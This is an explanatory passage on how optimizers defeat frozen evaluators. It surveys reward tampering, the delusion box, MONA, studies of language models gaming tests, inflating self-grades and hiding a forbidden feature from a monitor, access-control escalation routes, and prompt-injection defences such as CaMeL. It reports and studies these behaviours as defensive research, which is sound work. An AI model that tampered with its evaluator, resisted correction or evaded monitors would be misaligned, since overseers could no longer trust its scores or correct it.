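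The opposite mistake is to make φ too weak, which is easy to do if φ is just a list of tests. A proof of unrealizability still rules out the full behaviour, because any program with that behaviour would pass the tests. But a program that passes may handle only the tested cases, like the lookup table above.

Automatic program repair shows how serious this can be. A repair system called GenProg edits a faulty program until it passes a set of tests, at least one of which exposes the fault. The tests are frozen and the program is editable. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the patches from GenProg and two related systems. They reran the tests, then studied each patch that passed to see whether it really fixed the fault:

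| System | Patches examined | Gave correct outputs on the original tests | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |

GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 faults. Qi and colleagues found correct patches for two. (They also judged that 36 of the 105 were deliberate changes to the software rather than faults, but counted them anyway.)

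Of GenProg's 110 passing patches, 104 had the same effect as a single deletion, such as removing a line or making a function return early. Often the only test of a feature was the one that exposed its fault, so disabling the feature made the test pass. In one case the fault was in a check for numbers that were too large. The patches removed the check, which brought back a security hole that let remote attackers run their own code. Qi and colleagues then wrote Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 faults, compared with GenProg's 18, and correct patches for three.

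Better tests did not help GenProg find correct patches. Qi and colleagues added tests that exposed the incorrect patches and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the faults, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. They suggest that GenProg's search space may contain few correct patches, or that its search may be too inefficient to find them. Some evidence supports the first explanation. Another repair project's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 faults, but GenProg's contained only three of those patches.

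The table also shows that 304 of GenProg's patches failed the tests they were supposed to have passed. Many were for the programming language PHP, whose test script is itself written in PHP. Nobody edited that script, but GenProg ran it using the version of PHP it had just patched, so a patch could break its own test run. The surrounding code then counted some crashes as passes. Only 29 of the 196 accepted PHP patches really passed.

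## Trace what the optimizer can change about the frozen part's inputs

GenProg's patches interfered with a frozen test script by changing the software that ran it. An optimizer can also change only what the frozen part reads. In autoresearch, for example, the scoring function must get the trained model from `train.py`. If the function uses prediction errors that the model itself computes, the agent can write a model that always returns zero. The formula in `prepare.py` would then correctly compute a perfect score of 0 bits per byte.

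A designer can look for such routes by listing everything the frozen part reads and tracing each item back to see whether the optimizer can affect it. Researchers have a systematic way of doing this for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to get as much reward as possible. The obvious part to freeze is the reward function, the program that computes the reward.

### Three targets for tampering

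Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe three things an agent might tamper with:

- The reward function itself. In some versions of a Super Mario game, a particular sequence of moves lets the player run arbitrary code. A capable agent could use this to set its own score.
- The feedback that trains the reward function. An agent that receives updates from its manufacturer might write its own update and install that instead.
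- The inputs to the reward function. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving.

Freezing the reward function's code deals with only part of this list. The robot hand that hovered in front of the camera and the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that stopped writing markers each changed an input.

Everitt and colleagues don't count every undeserved reward as tampering. The creatures that scored as jumpers by falling over weren't tampering, because the formula they exploited was badly chosen but received accurate measurements. Whether an action is tampering also depends on what the designer intended. A robot can change what its camera sees by turning its head or by holding a photograph in front of the lens, and only the designer's intentions make the second action tampering.

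### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram shows a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. Squares stand for the agent's actions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one node may affect another. A dotted arrow into an action shows what the agent knows when it chooses that action.

Each way of getting reward is a path along the arrows:

| Path | What the agent does |
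|---|---|
| action → state of the world → reward | Does the task, or at least changes the world |
| action → reward function → reward | Rewrites the function |
| action → feedback → reward function → reward | Influences the function's training |
| action → sensor → observation → reward | Changes what the function sees |

Everitt and colleagues use these diagrams to find instrumental goals, things an agent has an incentive to bring about because they increase its reward. Something can be an instrumental goal only if it lies on a path from one of the agent's actions to one of its rewards. If every path from it to a reward runs through the agent's later actions, the agent's only possible incentive is to make it more informative.

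A diagram can therefore prove that an incentive is absent, but not that one is present, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. The proof of absence holds only if the diagram includes every arrow, which can be hard to ensure. In Thompson's evolved chip, for example, cells influenced the output without any wired path to it.

### Rocks and diamonds with numbers

Everitt and colleagues' running example is a small grid on which an agent can push diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds there but no rocks, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds minus the number of rocks. The reward function that the agent actually has contains two settings:

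R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The settings should be +1 and −1, but the agent starts with −1 and +1, so it earns reward for rocks. A user on the grid corrects both settings if the agent visits. Two other squares each flip one setting when the agent steps on them.

Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all of them. If we ignore the time it takes to move things, we can work out which plan earns the most under each design:

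| Design | Best plan for the agent | Reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editable function | Flip the diamond setting to +1 and push in everything | 3 | −1 |
| Function frozen with the correct settings | Push in the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Function frozen with the initial settings | Push in both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Function frozen with the correct settings, editable sensor | Cover the view with fake diamonds | 4 | 0 |

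Freezing the function works if its settings are correct and its inputs are accurate. If the settings are wrong, the freeze also stops the user from correcting them, and the result is worse than with the editable function.

In the last design, the function's only input is a view of the four squares next to the agent. The agent can add a fake diamond to this view by visiting a particular square, like taping a picture to a camera lens. After four visits, all four squares in the view appear to contain a diamond. If the agent then stands where the goal area fills the view, the function counts four diamonds, even though the real diamond hasn't moved and the function hasn't changed.

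### The delusion box

An agent that could rewrite all of its inputs would be an extreme case of the fourth design. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagine a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. All of the agent's observations pass through the box, which initially leaves them unchanged, but the agent can program it to alter them.

Suppose the agent isn't sure that the box exists, and gives it probability P. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and r̄ is the average reward the agent expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Ring and Orseau compare two options:

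- If the agent programs the box to show a reward of 1, it expects at least P × 1.
- If it doesn't, it expects at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes a perfect reward in a world without a box.

The first is larger when P > 1 / (2 − r̄). An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will use the box once it is more than about 67% sure the box exists. At an average of 0.9, the threshold rises to about 91%, so an agent that expects more reward has to be more certain before it uses the box.

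Ring and Orseau consider three other idealized agents. The first seeks a goal that it recognizes by its observations, so it programs the box to show those observations. The second tries to predict its inputs correctly, so it makes them predictable. The third tries to learn as much as possible about its environment, and it has no lasting use for the box because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. But such an agent doesn't help a designer who wants some other task done.

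Ring and Orseau note that requiring proofs, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does, doesn't help either. The machine stores its reward as an input from outside, so a proof that the box increases this reward would be valid.

Everitt and colleagues point out that sharing a sensor with the reward function discourages an agent from this sort of tampering, because an agent that fills the sensor with fake diamonds also blinds itself. If the reward function has its own sensor, the agent can corrupt that one and still see where it is going. Frozen evaluators usually have their own inputs, so designers can't count on this deterrent.

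### Scoring the future with today's reward function

One remedy leaves the reward function editable but changes how the agent makes plans. At time k, an ordinary agent chooses its plan to maximize

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), summed over future times t

where S_t is the state of the world at time t and Θ_t is the reward function in force at that time. Everitt and colleagues trace an alternative, current-reward optimization, to Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines. It replaces Θ_t with the function in force now:

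Σ R(S_t; Θ_k), summed over the same times

This removes the path from an action to reward through a future reward function. Here is how the two objectives rank three plans at the start, when the settings are wrong:

| Plan | Ordinary objective, per step | Current-reward objective, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Push in both rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Visit the user, then push in the diamond | 1 | −1 |
| Flip the diamond setting, then push in everything | 3 | 1 |

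The agent no longer gains by flipping the setting, because it judges the result by the old setting. But it now ranks visiting the user as the worst plan, because it foresees that it would pursue diamonds after the visit, and diamonds are bad under its current reward function. It therefore avoids the user and collects rocks. Everitt and colleagues call an agent that reasons this way "TI-considering", where TI stands for time inconsistency. Such an agent's actions can still influence its later actions through the future reward function, so it has a reason to protect that function from any change, including corrections.

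A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if its current reward function would guide all its later actions. This removes the remaining path, so the agent has no reason to prevent or seek corrections. In the original layout, the user is on the direct route to the rocks, so the agent gets the correction on the way and pursues diamonds from then on.

The drawback of this design is that the agent is indifferent to changes in its reward function. If one of the squares that flip a setting were on the shortest route, the agent would step on it. It also does nothing to protect the function from accidents, and may spend a while pushing rocks into the goal area and then remove them after a correction.

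Both versions assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read it, the agent might change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. Both versions also assume that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on the function's own settings. The TI-considering version further assumes that changes to the function don't reveal anything useful about the world. Otherwise the agent might alter the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

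### Learning what the user wants

Two other remedies let an agent plan for corrections without controlling them. In direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact about the world, and the user's feedback as evidence about it. The agent can't change that fact, so its actions can't affect its reward by changing the reward function. In the grid, it visits the user as soon as possible to find out what to collect.

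The agent still has a reason to influence the feedback, because better information leads to better choices later. Everitt and colleagues warn that it could even forcefully interrogate the user. Direct learning also requires the designer to specify how feedback relates to what the user wants. The agent can't learn this relation from experience, because it never observes the intended reward. If the designer gets the relation wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

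The other remedy uses a counterfactual reward function. The agent works out what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and then scores its real actions with that function. In the grid, the harmless policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Its real actions toward the user or the settings don't change this reward function.

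This assumes that the agent can learn how users make corrections, and that users would behave the same way in the imagined case. As a side effect, the agent may ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the harmless policy. That could be a serious problem if the user is responding to something the agent has just done.

### Rewarding what the agent believes

None of these remedies deals with fake diamonds. In principle, a reward function based on the whole history of actions and observations could. In the grid, it could give a reward only if the agent takes one step up, one step right and then stops, which is the best way to collect the diamond. But the designer would have to know the right moves to write this function, and would then not need an optimizer to find them.

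Bill Hibbard's more practical proposal is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that can plan has an internal model that predicts what it will see next. If the agent has taped fake diamonds to its own lens, a good model will account for this, since the fakes move with the agent and it can remove them. Covering the view then no longer changes the reward, because the agent doesn't believe the goal area is full of diamonds.

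This works only if the agent's model is accurate. Hibbard accepts this in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, but argues that an agent with a bad model will fail in simpler ways first, such as by trying to dry its hair with a pistol. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether it has done the task, or its beliefs can't reflect that.

Freezing a reward function is harder when the function takes the model's beliefs as input, because training can change how the model records them. Everitt and colleagues imagine a model that records 90% confidence in one state over another as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The frozen function would then reward the opposite behaviour, even though neither the world nor the function had changed. A TI-considering agent would have a reason to prevent such retraining.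 A TI-ignoring agent would not, but the designer would still have to update the function whenever the model changed.

### Blocking a path and removing the incentive

The remedies above leave the agent able to tamper but give it no reason to. A designer could instead make tampering impossible, for instance by putting the sensor in a locked box. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. For coding agents, however, *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes restricting access to the tests as generally simpler than changing the model's internal representations. Its experiments deliberately let a language model rewrite its own tests during training, and the model learned to replace the checks with print statements that always pass.

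A lock works whatever the optimizer is trying to do, but it blocks only the routes the designer knows about. Removing the incentive to tamper can also cover unknown routes, but only if the agent actually pursues the objective in the diagram. Selection can also bring the incentive back. Suppose a designer trains a hundred agents that are indifferent to tampering and keeps the one that records the highest reward. If one of them covers its sensor by accident, the designer will probably keep that one.

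An available route can do harm even if agents never come to rely on it. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes small reinforcement learning agents trained with a reward found by automated search. When they had a free "reset" action, their learning of a gridworld task collapsed. But in the last tenth of training they used the action on only 7.9% of steps, below the 14.3% expected from random choice. Blocking the action would still have helped in this case.

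### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way to remove one kind of incentive in practice. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that come after it. An agent can therefore learn to spend one step corrupting an evaluation and collect the benefit later. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each action only on the reward for that step:

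reward for the step = immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step.

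The MONA paper compared its method with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. A second model judged whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked for code to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less of the measured reward but did better on good tests it hadn't seen.

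In the second setting, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision based only on its summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's finances did so 70% of the time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, and a monitor that looked for references to nationality found almost nothing. The agent had learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the swap did not change its score.

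The third setting was a gridworld in which a camera ended the episode as soon as it saw a box fall into a hole. An agent could block the camera with one box and then earn a reward for pushing in each of the two boxes. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final figures from the released data:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
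| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

In another test, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training it with MONA made it stop. This is good evidence that MONA changes which behavior earns reward, and doesn't merely keep agents from discovering that they can block the camera.

But the gridworld result depends on an unusually good overseer. The researchers calculated its approval from a policy that already did the task perfectly. Heath replaced this overseer with a learned one, and in the best run the agent never blocked the camera but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may not have had time to learn either behaviour.

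How the overseer forms its judgement also matters. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the result of that decision served as the approval. The frozen copy never changed, but the agent wrote all of its input. The agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of the summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. It also gives up good strategies that the overseer wouldn't understand in advance. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they think monitoring is enough, and present it as preparation for agents whose cheating people can no longer detect.

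### Tampering by language models

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the best-known early experiment, in which Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions in a new setting without being trained to. They did so in less than 1% of attempts, but neither retraining them not to game the earlier tasks nor harmlessness training eliminated the behaviour. The review notes that such a series of tasks may not arise naturally.

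Later studies tested agents without this special training. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that all three commercial coding agents it examined gamed programming problems in some way, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted or modified the test file. Newer reasoning models from Anthropic gamed the problems less often than older ones. In *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), agents doing machine learning tasks tried to tamper with the evaluator in half of the episodes. These results may differ as much because of the tasks as because of the models.

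In all these cases, the agents could edit the evaluator. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) studied a reward rule that models couldn't edit but whose only input they controlled. A model answered a question and graded its own answer, and the rule set the reward equal to the grade. They prove that if a perfect grade earns 1 and honest work earns at most r < 1, choosing the perfect grade is better by at least 1 − r, however much the model values future rewards.

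Researchers trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks under three conditions. In the first, an outside measure of quality determined the reward. In the second, the models also graded themselves, but their grades didn't affect the reward. In the third, the models' own grades were the reward. When Llama summarized news articles in the third condition, its reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries stayed at about 0.05. When the outside measure determined the reward, quality was about 0.20.

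The incentive caused only part of the grade inflation. For summaries, the grades exceeded the measured quality by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so the incentive accounts for roughly 0.37 of the gap and the rest is ordinary overconfidence. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right, so a model can tamper with an input and also do the task.

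Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested larger models on text versions of standard safety gridworlds. In one, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can also step on a square that makes all the tomatoes look watered. GPT-5-mini earned an average reward of 13.26 based on how many tomatoes looked watered, but only 3.41 based on how many actually were. For Qwen3-235B-Instruct, both figures were 5.01.

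The prompts didn't explain the task or its rules, so GPT-5-mini's behavior may not have been a deliberate violation. Good scores can be just as hard to interpret. In another gridworld, a Qwen model seemed to accept being shut down, but its reasoning misidentified the shutdown square as an object to collect. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on some of the gridworlds and found that the gap between observed and intended reward grew. They didn't train on the tomato task, so this result doesn't show that training makes input tampering worse.

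*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that a self-modifying system keeps its modified code from one round to the next. If one version changes how the system collects or reports results, every later version starts with that change, so the evaluator keeps receiving altered inputs even without further tampering.

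## Work out what the permitted actions can achieve together

An optimizer can also change a frozen part through other programs. Suppose the operating system stops an agent from writing to `prepare.py` but lets a backup program write to it, and the agent can edit the backup folder. The agent can then change the backup copy and ask the program to restore it. The rules permit every step because the backup program, not the agent, writes to `prepare.py`.

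Computer security researchers have studied this problem since the early 1970s. They often start from an access matrix, a table with a row for each subject (a user or a running program) and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists what the subject may do to the object:

| | `prepare.py` | Backup folder | Backup program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Read | Read, write | Run |
| Backup program | Read, write | Read | |

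The agent has a way to change the file, but a designer will find it only by combining the four entries outside the top left cell. A designer who checks that cell alone will conclude that the agent can't change the file.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run somebody else's program on private data without the program leaking that data to its owner. Taking away the program's right to send messages isn't enough. Lampson sorts the remaining channels into three groups:

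- **Storage.** The program might leave data in a temporary file. Even the right to read a file can be enough, if opening the file stops others from writing to it. Another program can test whether the file is locked, and each test reveals one bit.
- **Legitimate channels.** The owner has to see the bill for the service, and the amount can encode information.
- **Covert channels.** These were never meant for communication. For example, a program can vary how heavily it loads the machine, and another program can notice the change in speed.

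Under Lampson's rules for confinement, the program may not remember anything between calls, and any program it calls must be either trusted or confined too. The customer must also control what goes into the bill and the covert channels, which may mean slowing the program down on purpose. Because this takes a lot of resources, Lampson suggests that some customers could settle for a limit on how much information the covert channels can carry.

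Limiting how much information can leak may not help much against capable agents. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that such a limit need not reduce the harm. If two agents have worked out their plans in advance, one can use a single bit to tell the other which plan to carry out.

### Why no algorithm can check every system

Access matrices change as users create files and share them. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, describe these changes as commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, makes a fixed list of changes. This one lets a file's owner share it:

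if *own* is in the cell (owner, file), then enter *read* into the cell (friend, file)

A right leaks when a command enters it into a cell of the matrix that didn't contain it. A starting matrix is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Many leaks are intended, as when Sam lets Joe read a file. To find out what Joe could do next, Harrison and colleagues suggest removing Sam, and anyone else Sam trusts, from the matrix before testing whether it is safe.

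They prove that no algorithm can carry out this test for every system. The proof builds a Turing machine, a simple model of a general-purpose computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, out of nothing but rights:

1. Each square of the tape is a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order.
2. The symbol on a square is a right that the subject has to itself. The machine's current state is another such right, which belongs to the subject whose square the machine is reading.
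3. Each rule of the machine becomes a command. It checks for the current state and symbol, replaces the symbol, and gives the new state to a neighbouring subject. At the end of the tape, a command creates a new subject.
4. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state.

Deciding whether a Turing machine reaches its final state is a form of the halting problem, so no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary matrix is safe. This result, like Rice's theorem, does not rule out proving that a particular system is safe.

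Harrison and colleagues also found that an algorithm can always decide the special case in which each command makes only one change. A command can't both create an object and assign rights to it, so creating extra objects doesn't help reach a leak, and the algorithm only has to try sequences of commands up to a certain length. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the analysis of how hard this case is to decide. Harrison and colleagues had assumed that deletions never matter, but deleting a right and entering it again counts as a leak.

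The special case is too narrow for real systems, because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes. Banning the creation of new subjects and objects also makes the question decidable, but the answer may take impractically long to compute. *The Typed Access Matrix Model* (Sandhu, 1992) states that most security policies of practical interest fall into the undecidable cases.

### The take-grant model

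One response is to fix the commands in advance and choose ones that are easy to analyse. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, represents a system as a graph, with an arrow from x to y for the rights that x has to y. Subjects can change the graph in only four ways:

- **Take:** if x has the *take* right to y, x can copy any right that y has.
- **Grant:** if x has the *grant* right to y, x can give y any right that x has.
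- **Create:** x can make a new object or subject and have any rights to it.
- **Remove:** x can give up its own rights.

In a small example adapted from one of Snyder's, an agent has the grant right to a helper program, and the helper can write to a file. The agent has no rights to the file and can't take rights from the helper.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent creates a container. | The agent has take and grant rights to the container. |
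| 2 | The agent grants the helper the grant right to the container. | The helper can put rights into the container. |
| 3 | The helper grants the container the right to write to the file. | The container holds the write right. |
| 4 | The agent takes that right from the container. | The agent can write to the file. |

Nobody directly gave the agent the right to write, and the original arrow between the agent and the helper seems to point the wrong way for the agent to get anything from the helper.

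If everything in the graph is a subject, x can obtain a right to y exactly when some subject has that right and a chain of take or grant arrows connects x to that subject, whichever way the arrows point. Passive objects such as files complicate the condition, but an algorithm can still test it in time proportional to the size of the graph. Bishop points out in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* that this remains true even though subjects can create as many new objects as they like.

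The test assumes that every subject cooperates, which may be too pessimistic. In the example, the agent can't succeed unless the helper carries out step 3. Snyder also analyses theft, in which subjects that start with a right refuse to grant it to anyone. A thief then needs to obtain the take right to one of those subjects. Nobody in the example has the take right to the helper, so theft is impossible. Snyder also shows how to calculate the smallest number of subjects that must act, which is two in the example. A designer could use this number to decide which routes to close first, starting with those the optimizer can complete alone.

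The fast test depends on crude rules. A subject with the grant right to another can pass on every right it has, so the model can't express a rule like "you may share read access but not write access". The four rules also cover only rights. Bishop adds rules for information, which can spread even when rights don't. If a helper reads an answer key and writes to a log that the agent can read, the agent may learn the answers without ever having a right to the key.

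### Permission and authority

In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro distinguish what a program may do directly (its permission) from every effect it can bring about, including through other programs (its authority). Suppose Alice may read a password file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies. Bob then has the authority to read the file, but not permission.

An access matrix lists permissions. A designer can find an upper limit on authority by assuming that every program will do everything its permissions allow. This gives a reliable "no" for some effects, but only a "maybe" for the rest. Changing a "maybe" to "no" requires knowing how particular programs behave. In the backup example, the agent may be able to change `prepare.py`, according to the matrix. If the backup program restores only copies whose digital signature it has checked, and the agent can't produce a valid signature,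 the answer is "no", even though the matrix hasn't changed.

Miller and Shapiro argue that ordinary operating systems give most programs far too much authority, and compare two Unix commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, `cp` receives two file names and has to open the files itself, so it needs access to any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes them to `cat`, which could do its job with access to nothing else. Yet `cat` normally runs with all of the user's permissions, just as `cp` does.

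In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy describes what can happen when a program has more authority than its user. At Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, a compiler had permission to write in its own directory to record usage statistics. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing information.

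The compiler's code for writing debugging output had been correct until somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. Checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and banning the whole directory would have blocked legitimate uses. Tymshare let the compiler specify whether it was using its own authority or the user's, but some programs needed more than two kinds of authority.

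A frozen evaluator can be a confused deputy too. If the evaluator can write to the official score log and lets a candidate name the file for its error messages, the candidate may be able to give the log's name and make the evaluator overwrite it, even though the candidate has no permission to edit the log.

### How capabilities limit authority

Hardy's solution is capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name an object and carry the right to use it. The compiler would have one for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file couldn't supply one, so the compiler wouldn't have to check file names.

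Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control systems and object capabilities are fundamentally different. Capabilities can seem like just another way to store an access matrix because a row of the matrix looks like a list of capabilities.

In the systems that Miller and Shapiro describe, a program can get a reference by starting with it, by creating the object it refers to, or by receiving it in a message. A program can send a second program a reference to a third only if it already has references to both. If no references connect two groups of programs, the groups can never become connected, whatever code they run. A designer can therefore find an upper limit on a program's authority by tracing the graph of references.

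Programmers can build more precise limits from ordinary objects:

- **Revocation:** Alice gives Bob a reference to a forwarder, which passes his messages to Carol. Alice keeps a switch that turns the forwarder off.
- **Narrowing:** A forwarder passes on some requests, such as reading, and ignores the rest.
- **One-way communication:** One object accepts whole numbers and another returns the latest number. A program with only the first can send numbers but can't receive any, and neither object can pass on a capability.
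- **Confinement:** A customer creates a new program from a seller's code and supplies all its initial references. The customer then knows that it has no hidden connection to the seller, much as a buyer can see that no wires come out of a pocket calculator.

A designer could combine these to protect an evaluator. The candidate would get one object that returns training data and test questions, and another that accepts predictions. It would have no reference to the answers, the score log or the evaluator's code. The object that accepts predictions leads to the evaluator, so a search of the graph alone could not rule out that the candidate can reach the log. To rule that out, the designer has to inspect the two small objects and the evaluator, but not the candidate. This helps with Anderson's requirement that a check be small enough to verify.

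Capabilities don't close every route around a constraint. Miller and Shapiro set aside covert channels, so their analysis wouldn't detect a leak through the time an evaluator takes to respond. Capabilities also don't protect data that a program can work out for itself, such as a password it can guess. Finally, a designer can grant too much access. If an agent has write access to a whole project folder, it can change every configuration file in it, even when the system enforces permissions perfectly.

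### Proofs and type checks

seL4, a small operating system kernel based on capabilities, shows how far a structural rule can guarantee behaviour. Its developers produced machine-checked proofs about the kernel's C code. The integrity proof shows that a program can change only what its capabilities allow. The information-flow proof, a version of noninterference, shows that in suitably configured systems information moves only along permitted paths. The proofs assume that the hardware and some low-level code work correctly, and the information-flow proof excludes timing channels. They also take the initial distribution of capabilities as given, so a designer still has to choose it sensibly.

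*TACIT*, a system for AI agents described in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), uses a type checker in a similar way. The agent writes short programs in Scala 3 instead of calling tools directly. The type of each piece of code lists the capabilities it might use, and the compiler rejects code that uses a capability its type doesn't declare. Secret data arrives in a wrapper, and the agent can apply a function to the contents only if the function uses no capabilities and the result stays wrapped. The agent can therefore have a secret file processed, but can't print the result or send it anywhere.

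The compiler also forbids unchecked type conversions and code that inspects itself while running, because these would let a program hide the capabilities it uses. The design treats the agent and its language model as untrusted, but it relies on the compiler, the capability library and the software that runs the approved code.

Odersky and colleagues tested two models on 131 trials each. Some trials hid instructions in the files, and in others the user asked for secrets outright. Neither model's output contained a secret when the data was wrapped. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%. It revealed secrets in eight of the 11 trials where the user's request was malicious.

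The restrictions caused few problems in the other experiments. On simulated customer service tasks, three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better than with ordinary tool calls, perhaps because the compiler's error messages helped them. On software repairs, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% of the tasks instead of 43.3%. At most 8% of the programs for customer service tasks needed another attempt, and the compiler usually took less than a second.

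TACIT doesn't cover timing channels. An agent could also bypass the type checker by starting an outside program, so the guarantee depends on which commands the designer permits. The type checker doesn't verify that the agent's answer is right, so it wouldn't stop an agent from gaming a badly designed score with permitted operations.

### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) addresses prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an AI agent in a web page, email or other text that the agent will read. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it divides the work:

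1. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the outside text. It writes a plan as a short Python program.
2. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from the outside text, such as an email address.
3. An interpreter runs the plan. It attaches a label to each value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. (CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, although they differ from Hardy's references.)
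4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the designer's policies and allows or blocks the call.

A hidden instruction can change a value or determine which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a step to the plan. The policies have to deal with altered values, for example by blocking a payment if the recipient's name came from an untrusted email.

This protects an agent from outsiders, but an optimizer may write the plan itself. If the planning model included a step that games an evaluator, that step would be in the plan from the start, and only the policies could stop it. TACIT's assumptions fit an optimizer better because they allow for a hostile agent.

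CaMeL's guarantee also fails when several agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, connected agents that each ran CaMeL. One agent kept some outside text away from its own planner but included it in a message to another agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. The text could then change the second agent's plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this is possible in any such group of two or more agents if one of their tools returns untrusted data. (The proof assumes that users can ask for ordinary combinations of tool calls.)

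Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each message separate fields for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects a message if its instructions depend on the output of any tool, and it keeps the labels on data that passes between agents. The team compared three arrangements using five models. It measured attacks and ordinary task success on different benchmarks:

| Arrangement | Successful attacks | Average change in task success |
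|---|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% | Baseline |
| CaMeL for each agent | 0.2% | −21.6 points |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | −24.8 points |

The drop was smaller for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, at about 14 points for multi-CaMeL. Most failures happened because an agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data and couldn't add a step it later found it needed.

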